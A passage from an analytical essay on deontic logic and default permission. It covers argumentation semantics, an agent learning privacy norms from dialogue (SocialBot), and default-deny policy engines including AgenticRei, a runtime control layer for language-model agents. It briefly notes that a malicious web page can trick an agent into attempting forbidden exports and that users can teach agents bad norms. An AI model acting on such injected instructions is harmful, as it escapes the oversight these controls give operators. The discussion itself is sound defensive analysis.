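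Without the two weak permissions, n3 does not apply. Under stable semantics, n4 then forbids the assistant to contact the patient. This makes sense because n3 was meant for cases where the assistant is free to choose, and it is not free whichever of n1 and n2 prevails. Governatori and Rotolo report the same result for grounded semantics, but their definition seems to support neither n3 nor n4. The argument for n3 attacks the argument for n4, only the arguments for n1 and n2 could counter that attack, and grounded semantics accepts neither.

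Governatori concludes that approaches based on these semantics cannot properly model all of deontic reasoning. That follows only if an unresolved conflict should produce weak permissions, and the proofs do not show that it should.

### A semantics that turns conflict into permission

Governatori and Rotolo propose a semantics that does produce them, the *wp-semantics*. It builds a set of accepted arguments and a set of rejected arguments in rounds. Simplified slightly, the rules are:

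- Reject an argument for a duty if you have rejected one of its premises, or if you have accepted all the premises of an argument that attacks it.
- Accept an argument for a duty if you have accepted its premises and every argument that attacks it has a premise that fails.
- Accept a weak permission once you have rejected every argument for the contrary duty.

The first rule makes the difference. An argument can defeat another without being accepted itself, so two equally strong arguments can defeat each other. (The printed definition also lets one accept a duty after rejecting everything that attacks it. Taken literally, that would bring back both n1 and n2 in the second round, but the proofs use the stricter condition given here.)

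In the clinic's case, the rounds go as follows:

1. n1 and n2 both apply and attack each other, so we reject both the duty to send the summary and the duty not to send it.
2. Nothing else attacks the weak permissions to send and not to send, so we accept both.
3. The conditions of n3 now hold. The weaker n4 does not count as attacking it, so we accept the duty to contact the patient.
4. That duty attacks the duty not to contact the patient, so we reject the latter.

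The assistant must therefore wake the patient. If n3 and n4 had been equally strong, they would have defeated each other too, and the assistant would have been weakly permitted either to contact the patient or not to.

Governatori and Rotolo prove that each set of facts and rules has exactly one outcome under the wp-semantics, and that no two accepted arguments attack each other. They also prove that the wp-semantics accepts every argument that grounded semantics accepts. Since the wp-semantics rejects n4 in the example, this is another reason to doubt that grounded semantics supports n4.

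Logicians call this way of handling conflicts *ambiguity blocking*. The conflict affects only the disputed act, and later steps proceed as if neither duty existed. With *ambiguity propagation*, as in grounded semantics, anything that depends on the disputed act also remains in doubt. Governatori and Rotolo think legal reasoning supports both approaches, although the two are generally incompatible, and they plan to look for an argumentation framework that combines them.

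By the definitions of each system, an act a is weakly permitted in the following cases:

| Rules about a | Defeasible logic (2012) | Well-founded, grounded and sceptical stable semantics | wp-semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rule against a applies | yes | yes | yes |
| the only rules against a are circular | no | yes | yes |
| a rule against a conflicts with an equally strong rule requiring a | yes | no | yes |

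Governatori and Rotolo expect the wp-semantics to match defeasible deontic logic exactly, but circular rules look like an exception. Such rules never produce an argument against *a*, so nothing attacks the weak permission of *a*. In the 2012 logic, however, one cannot refute the prohibition of *a*.

### Whether an unresolved conflict should count as permission

The obvious objection is that the clinic has given the assistant two conflicting orders rather than leaving it free to choose, so the assistant will break one of them whatever it does.

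Governatori and Rotolo defend their view by ruling out the alternatives. If the conflicting orders come from different legal systems, each remains in force within its own system. If they come from the same system and both are in force, people face punishment whatever they do. If only one is in force, somebody must have chosen it without a rule for choosing, and the people involved could not have known the choice when they acted. That leaves the possibility that neither duty is in force, and the absence of a duty is a weak permission to do the opposite.

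This is a good argument against punishing the assistant for either choice. But a ban on punishment is not a permission, as von Wright pointed out about *nullum crimen*. The argument also leaves out the possibility that the system has not settled which duty is in force, as in grounded semantics.

The defence is weakest when the supposed permission creates a new duty. The captain of the Sea Watch 3 would have to work out that the two rules cancel, that the ship is therefore permitted not to assist, and that it must therefore keep clear. This is hardly fairer warning than a court's later choice between the rules. Governatori notes that an Italian tribunal held that maritime law prevailed in the actual case. A captain who followed this reasoning and kept clear would have failed in the duty to assist.

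The view works better in court. Governatori and Rotolo point out that a plaintiff who alleges a duty must justify the claim, whereas a defendant may be able to defeat it by showing that failing to act was weakly permitted. If an unresolved conflict prevents the plaintiff from establishing the duty, it is reasonable for the claim to fail, and the court does not have to decide that the defendant was free to choose.

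An assistant deciding what to do should distinguish conflict from silence. If nobody has mentioned summaries, sending one disobeys no instruction. If the clinic has both ordered and forbidden sending one, doing so disobeys an instruction, even if the act is weakly permitted in the logic. A program based on defeasible logic could report which case holds, because its refutation of the prohibition shows whether no rule for the prohibition applies or one applies but an equally strong rule blocks it. The clinic could then write separate rules for conflict and silence, which n3 treats alike.

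### Keeping both duties

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* treats norms as rules of inference, without the symbols O and P, and does not let conflicting norms cancel each other. Each norm has its own constraints. In one example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing scripture, unless it is night. The logic collects the norms' conclusions into *extensions*, each applying as many norms as possible without violating their constraints. Obligations and permissions have separate extensions, and every obligation also counts as a permission.

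A conclusion holds *credulously* if at least one extension contains it. Suppose the constraints on n1 and n2 prevent them from applying together. One obligation extension then contains sending the summary, and another contains not sending it. Sending and not sending are both credulously obligatory, whereas defeasible logic makes neither obligatory. The article defends the credulous approach by arguing that a sceptical one would exclude viable obligations too early.

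Permissions in these extensions come from the norms in the system, so the absence of a prohibition does not create them. Unlike weak permissions, they also remain when new norms are added, including prohibitions, because every old extension is part of some new one. If the clinic permits sending summaries and later bans it, sending one is still credulously permitted. An assistant that did whatever was credulously permitted could therefore disregard the ban. To avoid this, it would have to choose one extension and keep to it, but credulous reasoning does not determine which one.

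## An AI agent that learns norms from what people say

Somebody had to write the clinic's rules in a formal language before the programs could reason about them. An agent that takes instructions in conversation has to get its rules from ordinary sentences, and people keep changing their instructions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) describe such an agent in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. In their example, a woman named Karli first says, "Do not share my medical records." After marrying, she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", and after having children, "You must share my health conditions with my children." In von Wright's terms, Karli is the authority and the agent is the subject of her norms.

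Karli will never mention most of the things the agent could do with what it has learned about her. For these acts, the system offers a choice between prohibitive and permissive closure. Olson and colleagues equate permissive closure with weak permission and cite *Norm and Action*. Whether that is right depends on what the program does with Karli's sentences.

### From sentences to norm frames

The program stores each instruction as a *norm frame*, which has a context, a behaviour and an evaluation. For "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", these are:

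- context: Karli has a husband
- behaviour: the agent reveals one of Karli's prescriptions to him
- evaluation: Optional

The evaluation can also be Obligatory or Impermissible. A norm with an empty context applies in every situation. Each user has a separate store of frames, and each frame has a time stamp.

"Optional" means neither obligatory nor impermissible, so it is stronger than von Wright's P(a), which leaves open whether a is also obligatory. Olson (2025) defends reading "may" as "optional" in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral dissertation that contains an earlier version of the system. A speaker who gives an instruction should be as specific as possible, so one who thought the act obligatory would have said "must". But someone who asks "Can I eat here?" only wants to know whether eating is forbidden.

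In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), Olson and Forbus began with a program that builds frames from sentences. The program checks whether it already has a frame with the same context and behaviour, and adjusts its confidence in a norm as more evidence comes in. It first analyses "You should not do X" as "not (ought to do X)", which literally only denies that X is obligatory. A translation rule then records X as impermissible, which is what English speakers mean.

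Olson tested a later version on 105 sentences. Fifty stated norms, mostly from etiquette books and websites, and the rest described similar behaviour without stating a norm, such as "Karli yelled in the library." The program recognized 48 of the 50 norms and wrongly found a norm in two of the other sentences. Both norms it missed were permissions beginning "You can", such as "You can play songs at concerts." Two errors are too few to show that permissions are harder to recognize, but the effect of missing one depends on the agent's default. An agent that needs permission for everything will refuse to do what its user has just allowed.

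What people say is also only evidence of what they think. In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024), Olson and Forbus imagine a visitor to a remote island. A friend there whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public, but a barista whose boss has just scolded him yells at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor weighs each remark by how often he or she would be sincere in the speaker's position. By evening the visitor is fairly sure that shoes are not required, but unsure whether they are forbidden or optional. Von Wright's logic supports this caution, because a prohibition on wearing shoes also entails permission not to wear them.

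The order of the remarks should not matter on the island, because they are all evidence of the same custom, but it does matter with Karli, who can change her own norms by speaking.

Users can also teach an agent bad norms, so Olson and Forbus, in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, give the learner some moral axioms. In the dissertation's version, one axiom prohibits harming anybody, and the program relies on what people have told it only where it can derive nothing from the axioms. The 2026 system has no such axioms, so nothing overrides what Karli tells it.

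### Norms as checks on plans

The agent uses norms only to check plans that it already has. A *norm-guided plan* includes the precondition that some user believes the act is permissible, and if the agent cannot establish this, it does not carry out the plan. Karli's order to share her health conditions with her children only allows the agent to answer if they ask, and does not prompt it to raise the subject. When checking plans, the agent therefore treats both Obligatory and Optional frames as permissions.

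Von Wright would accept part of this, since on his account a command entails a permission. But the program leaves out the obligation that a command also imposes. If the agent never tells the children anything, it has disobeyed Karli, and the program cannot detect that. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limited view of planning with norms.

### The rules for each default

To apply a norm, the program has to recognize particular cases of it. A norm *covers* an act if doing the act always involves doing what the norm describes. The program tests this by adding the act to its facts, as if somebody had done it, and trying to derive the behaviour the norm describes. In Olson's example, telling someone that Karli has dementia counts as sharing her medical records because the knowledge base lists the first as a special case of the second. A norm is *active* if its context follows from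 the facts of the situation.

With prohibitive closure, the program tries to prove that an act is permissible:

- An act is permissible if an active permission covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission.
- A later prohibition defeats the permission if it is active and covers everything the permission covers.
- An earlier or later prohibition also defeats the permission if it is active and covers the act in question, but does not cover everything the permission covers.
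- If the program cannot prove that Karli believes the act permissible, it concludes that she believes it impermissible.

With permissive closure, it tries to prove the opposite:

- An act is impermissible if an active prohibition covers it and no permission defeats that prohibition.
- A later permission defeats the prohibition if it is active and the prohibition covers everything the permission covers.
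- If the program cannot prove that Karli believes the act impermissible, it concludes that she believes it permissible.

Both closure rules use negation as failure, and a program cannot sensibly apply both to the same act. If Karli has never mentioned an act, concluding that it is permitted would depend on failing to prove that it is forbidden, and vice versa. The same kind of loop left conflicting duties undefined under well-founded semantics. Olson and colleagues suggest prohibitive closure for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain information about a user, and permissive closure for simple acts, such as walking or sitting.

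### Karli's instructions step by step

Suppose that Karli has forbidden the agent to share her medical records and has then allowed it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. He asks about one of them. With prohibitive closure, the program reasons as follows:

1. Karli's permission is active and covers the act.
2. No later prohibition exists, because the ban came first.
3. The ban covers the act, but it also covers everything the permission covers, so the remaining exception does not apply.
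4. Nothing defeats the permission, and telling him is permissible.

With permissive closure, it reaches the same answer by another route:

1. The ban on sharing medical records is active and covers the act.
2. Karli later gave a permission for something that the ban covers, so the ban is defeated.
3. No other prohibition covers the act, so the program cannot prove that it is impermissible.
4. By the closure rule, telling him is permissible.

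Karli's permission makes the act permissible in the first derivation, but in the second it only removes a prohibition, and the default then makes the act permissible. Monti thought that all permissions work in this second way, as repeals of prohibitions, and under permissive closure the program can use them only in this way.

Suppose Karli now gives the order about her children and later repeats her original ban. The table shows the status of four acts after each statement. "Default" means that no active norm covers the act, so it is permissible under permissive closure and impermissible under prohibitive closure.

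| Karli's latest statement | Prescriptions to husband | Health conditions to children | Prescriptions to employer | Travel plans to husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | default | default | default | default |
| "Do not share my medical records" | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | default |
| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | permissible | impermissible | impermissible | default |
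| "You must share my health conditions with my children" | permissible | permissible | impermissible | default |
| "Do not share my medical records" | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | default |

For permissive closure, the table shows how the rules are evidently meant to work, but the rules as written work differently. The exception for later permissions applies even when the permission does not cover the act in question. When Karli's employer asks about her prescriptions, the ban covers the act, but Karli has since given a permission that lies within the ban. As long as the facts of the situation include her having a husband, that permission is active and defeats the ban entirely. The program then concludes that Karli believes it is permissible to tell her employer.

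This must be an oversight. The test is missing from both the code Olson prints for the rule and the description in the 2026 paper. Adding the condition that the later permission covers the act in question would fix the rule. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus 2024) presents an earlier system that does not have the problem. If someone forbids cooking and then makes helping to cook optional, that calculus still forbids cooking vegetables alone.

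### Which norm prevails

Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about conflicts between a permission and a prohibition. They distinguish three types of conflict, following Ross, the critic of strong permission. A conflict is *direct* if the two norms cover exactly the same acts, *indirect* if one covers everything the other does and more, and *intersecting* if they merely overlap. The theorems settle the status of the acts that both norms cover:

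| Conflict | Later norm | Acts that both norms cover |
|---|---|---|
| direct | permission | permissible |
| direct | prohibition | impermissible |
| indirect, with the permission narrower | permission | permissible |
| indirect, with the permission narrower | prohibition | impermissible |
| indirect, with the prohibition narrower | either | impermissible |
| intersecting | either | impermissible |

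(The paper's formal definition of when one norm "subsumes" another runs the opposite way from its proofs, which treat the wider norm as subsuming the narrower one.)

Karli's medical records illustrate the last two rows. If she says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", the agent may share everything in her records with her husband except her prescriptions, regardless of which statement came first. If she gives the same permission but also says "Do not upset my husband", the agent may share her records only when doing so does not upset him.

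So a later general permission leaves a narrow prohibition in force, but a later general prohibition overrides a narrow permission. If someone says "You may share my medical records" to cancel an earlier, narrower restriction, the restriction still holds. This bias towards refusing suits private information, because Karli can always repeat a permission but cannot take back a disclosure.

The theorems are useful because they show which norm prevails. They add little to the paper's guarantee that no act is both permissible and not permissible. With prohibitive closure, an act is proved impermissible only when it can't be proved permissible, so no act could be both, whatever the exceptions were.

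### When a permission covers every way of acting

The 2024 calculus is closer to standard deontic logic. It has no default rule, so acts that nobody has mentioned remain gaps. Weaker conclusions also follow from a permission. If Karli says that sharing her prescriptions is optional, it follows that sharing medical records in general is not impermissible, and that sharing any particular prescription is not obligatory. It does not follow that sharing any particular one is permissible.

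In the later system it does follow, because a permission extends to every more specific act, as on the open reading of permission. Olson admits that this inference is invalid in possible-world models and will sometimes give bad results when a speaker has not yet stated all the exceptions. He considers the assumption reasonably safe because speakers can add exceptions later. Adding them later helps less with medical information, because Karli may discover the missing exception only after the agent has disclosed something.

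The change also affects which norms conflict. The legal maxim *lex specialis* gives priority to the more specific norm. The 2024 paper calls it a red herring. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" do not conflict, since one can cook something else, so combining them requires no priority rule. But once a general permission covers every specific act, "You may share my medical records" conflicts with a ban on telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions. The later system needs its exception for narrower prohibitions to settle this, which brings back the maxim for prohibitions.

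If permissions extend downwards, a permission covers every method of using it that no other norm rules out. The advantage is that prohibitive closure can no longer forbid every particular way of using a permission, as von Wright's version could. But this goes well beyond what von Wright would count as strongly permitted. Under these rules, the manager who said "you may answer invitations" would also have permitted calls that imitate the manager's voice.

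Combined acts are a more serious difficulty. Suppose Karli forbids the agent to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent considers reading him a page that lists her prescriptions and diagnoses. Reading it involves telling him about her prescriptions, so the permission covers it. The ban does not defeat the permission, because it came earlier and covers everything the permission covers. Reading out the page is permissible, even though telling him a diagnosis by itself is not.

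Karli could prevent this by specifically forbidding the agent to share her diagnoses. The default prohibition does not help, because only a prohibition she has stated can defeat a permission. Whoever writes the plan should therefore make the agent check each piece of information separately.

### How far the two defaults agree

The 2026 paper proves its theorems for prohibitive closure and says that they also hold for permissive closure, except when the user has stated no norms at all. This is roughly right about conflicts between two norms, once the missing condition is added. But the two defaults still differ on every act that no active norm covers, such as telling Karli's husband about her travel plans, however many norms she has stated about her medical records.

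They can even disagree about an act that several norms cover. Suppose Karli makes four statements in this order:

1. "Do not share my medical records."
2. "Do not write to my husband."
3. "You may share my prescriptions."
4. "You may send my husband reminders."

The agent considers writing to remind her husband to collect one of her prescriptions. Under prohibitive closure, it needs a single permission that neither ban defeats. The second ban defeats the permission to share prescriptions for this act, because sharing a prescription need not involve writing to her husband. The first ban defeats the permission to send reminders in the same way, so the reminder is impermissible.

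With permissive closure, even in its repaired form, a later permission that lies within a ban is enough to defeat it. The third statement defeats the first, and the fourth defeats the second, so the reminder is permissible. This seems closer to what Karli meant, since she has relaxed both bans that blocked it.

### The SocialBot experiment

Olson and colleagues tested their approach with SocialBot, an agent that talks to people through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic subjects they like or dislike, say who may learn about these preferences, and ask about other people's. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure to protect users' privacy.

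Suppose Karli has said that she likes AI and that SocialBot must share her likes about AI. Another user, Jan, asks what Karli likes. SocialBot's plan for answering has four preconditions:

1. It collects the facts of the conversation, which serve as the context for Karli's norms.
2. It identifies the question as one from Jan about Karli's likes.
3. It looks up what Karli likes and finds AI. If it had found nothing, it would have replied "I don't know."
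4. It checks whether Karli believes that telling Jan is permissible. Her order counts as a permission and covers the act, so SocialBot answers. Otherwise it would have said "Sorry I can't say."

The researchers tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues that they wrote. In each, one user states two preferences and two norms, and then another user asks a question. The researchers supplied the correct replies by hand, and SocialBot gave the correct reply in every case.

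The experiment compares the agent only with a program that picks at random from five possible replies, and a perfect score on so many dialogues easily rules out chance. The paper says that language models have proved open to manipulation, but the experiment does not include one, or any other method of resolving conflicts. Even a program that always refused might do much better than chance, because most kinds of conflict end in a prohibition under these rules.

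In one of the dialogues, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected reply is "I can't say." This follows from the theorems, because the two norms only overlap and the prohibition therefore prevails. But Plato might well have meant the second remark as an exception to the first, in which case SocialBot should have mentioned the juice. The perfect score confirms that the program turns sentences into frames and applies the rules correctly. Finding out whether the rules match what people mean would require asking the people who gave the instructions.

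Olson and colleagues say that the dialogues cover all possible cases of conflict. The dialogues may cover every kind of conflict between two norms, but Karli's opening example has three norms, and the reminder case needs four. The experiment also could not reveal the fault in the rule for permissive closure, because SocialBot uses only prohibitive closure.

The paper lists several limitations. The experiment uses artificial dialogues and a single type of act, sharing a preference. The system follows one person's norms at a time, so it cannot weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's. It does not model how obligations interact with optional acts. The proofs assume that the agent has enough background knowledge to recognize when one act is a case of another.

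That last assumption matters even with prohibitive closure. Suppose Karli allows the agent to share her prescriptions and later forbids it to share her medical records. If the knowledge base does not say that prescriptions are medical records, the agent will not recognize that she has withdrawn her permission, and it will go on sharing them. Prohibitive closure does not prevent this, because it applies only where Karli has given no permission.

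### Comparison with von Wright's permissions

An Optional frame records an explicit permission. Karli is the authority for this permission and has announced it, so it meets von Wright's conditions for a strong permission, at least until she forbids the act. With prohibitive closure, everything the program classifies as permissible is based on an explicit permission or an order. The closure rule does not affect SocialBot's decisions, because SocialBot refuses any act that fails its permissibility check, whether or not the program also derives that Karli believes the act impermissible.

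With permissive closure, the program concludes that an act is permissible only by failing to prove that it is impermissible. It therefore gives the same answer whether Karli has expressly allowed the act or has never thought about it. Von Wright distinguished these two cases, and the program's answer does not, although its frames would still show the difference.

The conclusion is also stronger than weak permission. If Karli has never mentioned her travel plans, telling her husband about them is weakly permitted, even if the idea would horrify her, because weak permission depends only on what she has issued. The program concludes that she *believes* telling him is permissible, which may be false even if the program has a perfect record of everything she has said. In *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright supposes that every authority is indifferent to the status of a great many acts, but under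 permissive closure the program attributes to Karli an opinion on all of them.

Olson and colleagues insist on distinguishing statements from beliefs. Karli bans sharing her medical records, and they call the inference that she objects to her mother seeing her prescriptions an estimate. The default conclusion is also an estimate, but it is based on no statement. Prohibitive closure similarly goes beyond the evidence when it infers "she believes it impermissible" from "we cannot show that she believes it permissible". This is harmless in SocialBot because refusing requires only that we cannot show she believes it permissible.

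The programmer chooses the default and Karli has issued no such rule, so it is also not a closure rule of the kind von Wright found in *nullum crimen*. If the agent tells her husband about her travel plans and she objects, the agent cannot reply that she had permitted the disclosure. It can say at most that she had not forbidden it and that the programmer had guessed she would not mind.

A later prohibition defeats even an explicit permission for the acts that both cover, wherever both norms are active. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's terms, Karli's permissions cancel earlier prohibitions but do not bar later ones. With permissive closure, a permission given when nothing was forbidden therefore never affects the program's answers, even after later prohibitions.

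This is reasonable as long as Karli is the only authority, since she may change her mind and has promised nothing. It would be a defect if the agent also took orders from others. A hospital clerk who said "do not share patients' records" could then undo what Karli had allowed, unless the system ranked the two speakers.

### Forbearances and refusals

The behaviour in a norm frame is a combination of positive statements, such as "the agent reveals a prescription" and "the recipient is Karli's husband". It cannot contain "the agent does not reveal a prescription", so prohibitive closure applies to acts but not to forbearances, the restriction von Wright proposed. If Karli has said nothing, sharing her records is impermissible, but the program never evaluates whether not sharing them is permissible, so von Wright's contradiction does not arise.

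The protection depends on how someone describes the acts. "Withholding a test result from Karli's doctor" is a positive description, so somebody could enter it as a behaviour like any other. If Karli has not mentioned test results, the program will then infer that disclosing one to her doctor and withholding it are both impermissible. The formal guarantee of consistency still holds, because the program treats these as two unrelated acts. But when the doctor asks for the result, the agent has to do one or the other, and the program cannot detect the contradiction, even though it has inferred that Karli objects to both.

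SocialBot avoids this because it does not check its refusals against anybody's norms. When it cannot establish that it may answer, it says "Sorry I can't say". It acts as if it had a general permission to forbear from sharing, even where Karli has ordered it to share.

However, a refusal can itself reveal information. SocialBot looks up Karli's preferences before it checks her norms, and says "I don't know" if it finds none. So if Jan asks what Karli likes and SocialBot replies that it can't say, Jan can infer that Karli has told it about something she likes. Karli may never have permitted SocialBot to reveal even that much, but the prohibitive default does not apply to the refusal because no plan checks that reply against her norms.

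## Default permission and default denial in policy languages

SocialBot checks norms inside its plans, but organizations that protect files, databases and software tools usually use a separate *policy engine*. Before a program opens a file or calls a tool, it sends a request to the engine, which compares the request with rules written in a *policy language* and returns a decision. The engine must return a decision for every request, so the language's designers have to specify the decision for acts that no rule mentions.

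### What an engine returns when no rule applies

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard from the industry body OASIS. Each rule has the effect Permit or Deny, but an engine can also return NotApplicable or Indeterminate as its decision. NotApplicable means that no policy applies to the request. Indeterminate means that the engine could not evaluate the request, for example because the network failed or a fact was missing.

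Suppose the clinic writes its norms in XACML. A request to disclose an appointment time gets Permit, a request to disclose a diagnosis gets Deny, and a request to send an insurer a summary of charges gets NotApplicable. NotApplicable marks a gap in the norms, so sending the summary is weakly permitted but not strongly permitted.

Somebody still has to decide whether the summary goes out, and XACML allows this to be settled either in the program that guards the resource or in the policy. A *deny-biased* guard refuses access unless the decision is Permit, and a *permit-biased* guard grants access unless the decision is Deny. The standard does not define how a guard with neither bias responds to NotApplicable. In the policy, the author can choose the deny-unless-permit algorithm, which returns Permit if any rule does and otherwise returns Deny, or the opposite algorithm, permit-unless-deny.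 These algorithms are the prohibitive and permissive closure rules, extended to errors as well as gaps. The algorithm is part of what the clinic has issued, whereas the guard's bias, like SocialBot's default, is a programmer's choice.

Both ways of denying by default block the summary, but they leave different records. The engine's decision is still NotApplicable with a deny-biased guard, while with deny-unless-permit it is Deny, the same as for the diagnosis. Deny-unless-permit also makes explicit prohibitions redundant, because it returns Permit if there is at least one Permit and Deny otherwise. The clinic could delete all its Deny rules without changing any decision.

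A draft successor to the standard, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the four decisions and both algorithms. For precision, it avoids the words "permission" and "right" and refers only to rules.

Cedar, a language that Amazon developed, has just two decisions. An author writes policies that either permit or forbid, and Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining them:

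1. If any forbid policy applies to the request, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy applies, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

Prohibitive closure is thus built into the language. An author who prefers a permissive default can still get one by writing a single policy that permits everything, since any forbid policy would still override it. That policy is the general permission von Wright described, issued as an ordinary norm.

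The introduction to writing policies in Cedar calls a denial explicit when a policy forbids the request and implicit when no policy permits or forbids it. Both return Deny, so a program that reads only the decision cannot distinguish them. The response also lists the policies that determined the decision, and this list is empty for an implicit denial. In one of the documentation's examples, Jane asks to view someone else's photo, which is tagged "Private". One policy lets her do anything with the photo, but another forbids everyone except the owner to view photos with that tag. The response is Deny and lists the second policy. If no policy had covered the photo, the response would have been Deny with an empty list.

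The difference matters when somebody adds a permit policy, because the new policy can override an implicit denial but not an explicit one. Cedar's designers want forbid policies to take precedence over every permit policy, present or future. This reverses the view of Alchourrón and Bulygin, who had thought of permissions as barring later prohibitions.

According to the AWS Security Blog, Cedar's developers used automated reasoning to prove that the engine denies by default and that forbid overrides permit. These guarantees do not cover a prohibition that the engine fails to evaluate. Cedar skips any policy that produces an error and reports the error alongside the decision, so that one faulty policy among a hundred does not shut down an application. If the skipped policy is a forbid policy, a permit policy can allow a request that should have been forbidden, because the default denial applies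 only when no permit policy does.

Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, has no built-in notion of permission. Policy authors define a value, usually called "allow", and state the conditions under which it is true. If none holds, the value is undefined, and a query gets what Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* calls an "undefined decision". Authors can add a line that makes the value false by default.

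Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* gives the example of a request from a user whose list of roles includes "admin". The rule looks for a separate field called "admin", which the request lacks, so the result defaults to false. This is safe, but it looks like a considered refusal when the request was only in an unexpected format.

An author could also try to record a real prohibition by adding a rule that makes "allow" false for anyone who is not an administrator. A tool that checks Rego code for mistakes reports such a rule as a bug because, according to Styra's *rule assigns default*, the policy would work the same without it. Removing the rule would not change the output, but it could remove the only evidence that somebody meant to forbid the act. To keep that evidence, the author has to define a second value, such as "deny", and decide how the two combine.

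ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language of the World Wide Web Consortium, is a vocabulary for licences and terms of use. Its policies can contain permissions and prohibitions and specify which prevail. Joshi, Finin and colleagues point out in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that ODRL has no enforcement model, so what happens to an unmentioned act depends on whoever implements it. They prefer Rei, a language based on deontic logic, which they use in AgenticRei, a system for controlling AI agents.

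| Language | Explicit permission | Explicit prohibition | No rule applies | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | yes | yes | NotApplicable, unless a closure algorithm replaces it | depends on the algorithm the author chooses |
| Cedar | yes | yes | Deny, naming no policy | prohibition wins |
| Rego | if the author defines one | if the author defines one | undefined, or the default the author sets | depends on how the author combines the values |
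| ODRL | yes | yes | not specified | permission or prohibition wins, as the policy specifies; otherwise the policy is void |
| Rei, in AgenticRei | yes | yes | DEFAULT-DENY | the rule with priority wins |

### Three verdicts in AgenticRei

AgenticRei stands between an agent based on a language model and everything the agent can act on. When the agent tries to call a tool or send a message to another agent, the system proceeds as follows:

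1. It reduces the attempt to a subject, an action and a resource, and discards any credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
2. It looks for prohibitions and permissions that match.
3. It returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, with any obligations that a permission carries.
4. On PERMIT it lets the action go ahead. Otherwise it blocks the action and sends the agent a message.

The language model has no part in the decision, so a forbidden export would fail even if a malicious web page tricked the agent into attempting it.

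Each policy in the paper contains a setting called ExplicitPermImplicitProh (explicit permission, implicit prohibition), which the policy's author issues along with the other norms. It is a prohibitive closure rule, meaning that it forbids any action not explicitly permitted. It applies only to actions the agent attempts, so it never forbids the agent to do nothing, and von Wright's contradiction cannot arise.

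One of the policies deals with exporting data. It prohibits the export of regulated datasets and permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance office. A separate statement gives the permission priority over the prohibition. By these rules, requests should receive the following verdicts:

| Request | Verdict |
|---|---|
| export a regulated dataset, with the credential | PERMIT |
| export a regulated dataset, without the credential | PROHIBIT |
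| export an unregulated dataset, with or without the credential | DEFAULT-DENY |

Under this policy alone, an approved agent can export sensitive data but not harmless data, which a policy writer presumably would not want. The separate verdict helps the administrator find the mistake, because DEFAULT-DENY in the log suggests that nobody has considered unregulated datasets, whereas PROHIBIT would indicate a rule that somebody wrote deliberately.

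Another policy in the paper contains one prohibition, on reading protected health information, and no permissions. The default already prevents the agent from reading anything, so the prohibition changes the verdict on health records from DEFAULT-DENY to PROHIBIT without changing what the agent can do. It would affect what the agent can do only if somebody later added a permission.

AgenticRei also returns DEFAULT-DENY if the engine crashes or takes too long, so the verdict does not prove that there is a gap in the policy. XACML reports those failures separately, as Indeterminate. The agent receives a "policy-violation message" for both explicit and default denials, so unless the message contains the verdict, the agent cannot tell whether anybody has forbidden what it tried to do.

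Joshi and colleagues claim that simpler engines cannot express the export policy, but this seems too strong for the policy's exception. Cedar's prohibition on viewing private photos has an "unless" clause for the owner, and a similar clause could exempt holders of a credential. Rei adds the ability to override a prohibition without rewriting it, which is useful if one authority issues the prohibition and another is entitled to make exceptions.

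They also argue that if a Rego or Cedar policy lists each type of health record by hand, a new type remains unprotected until somebody updates the list. AgenticRei avoids this by reasoning about categories, so a prohibition on reading health information covers genetic test results as soon as somebody classifies them as health information. But under a prohibitive default, an unlisted type of record is inaccessible unless some permission is broad enough to include it, such as a permission to read all files.

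A permission in Rei can carry an obligation. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's machines but must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei registers the obligation before it returns the result of the installation to the agent, sets a deadline, and alerts somebody if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues say that the system guarantees only that the obligation exists, and that fulfilling it is up to the agent. XACML is stricter at the moment of access, when a guard may grant a request that carries obligations only if it understands and will fulfil them.

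The installation policy contains no permission to send the notification. If sending it is a tool call, default denial would block it, and the agent would be unable to carry out its duty. To avoid this, the engine would have to treat obligatory actions as permitted, as von Wright's theory does, or the policy's author would have to write the permission separately.

Rei also has *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation. In von Wright's terms, these are permissions to forbear. For example, a payments agent that must report certain transactions to the authorities may have a dispensation for customers the law exempts.

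In preliminary measurements on one machine, the queries for permissions and prohibitions, plus any search for obligations, took less than 10 milliseconds in total, including less than one millisecond for the engine's own work. Checking every tool call is therefore practical, at least with policies like those in the prototype.

### Strong and weak compliance

Some policy languages classify an agent's acts without deciding whether to block them. *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) introduced one such language, AOPL, for agents in a changing environment. An AOPL rule can permit an action, prohibit it, make it obligatory or cancel an obligation. Rules can be strict or allow exceptions. A program translates them into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a set of rules can have several solutions.

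Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, restates Gelfond and Lobo's definitions. They apply to whatever an agent does at one moment, which may consist of several elementary actions:

- It is *strongly compliant* if the policy entails, for each elementary action, that the action is permitted.
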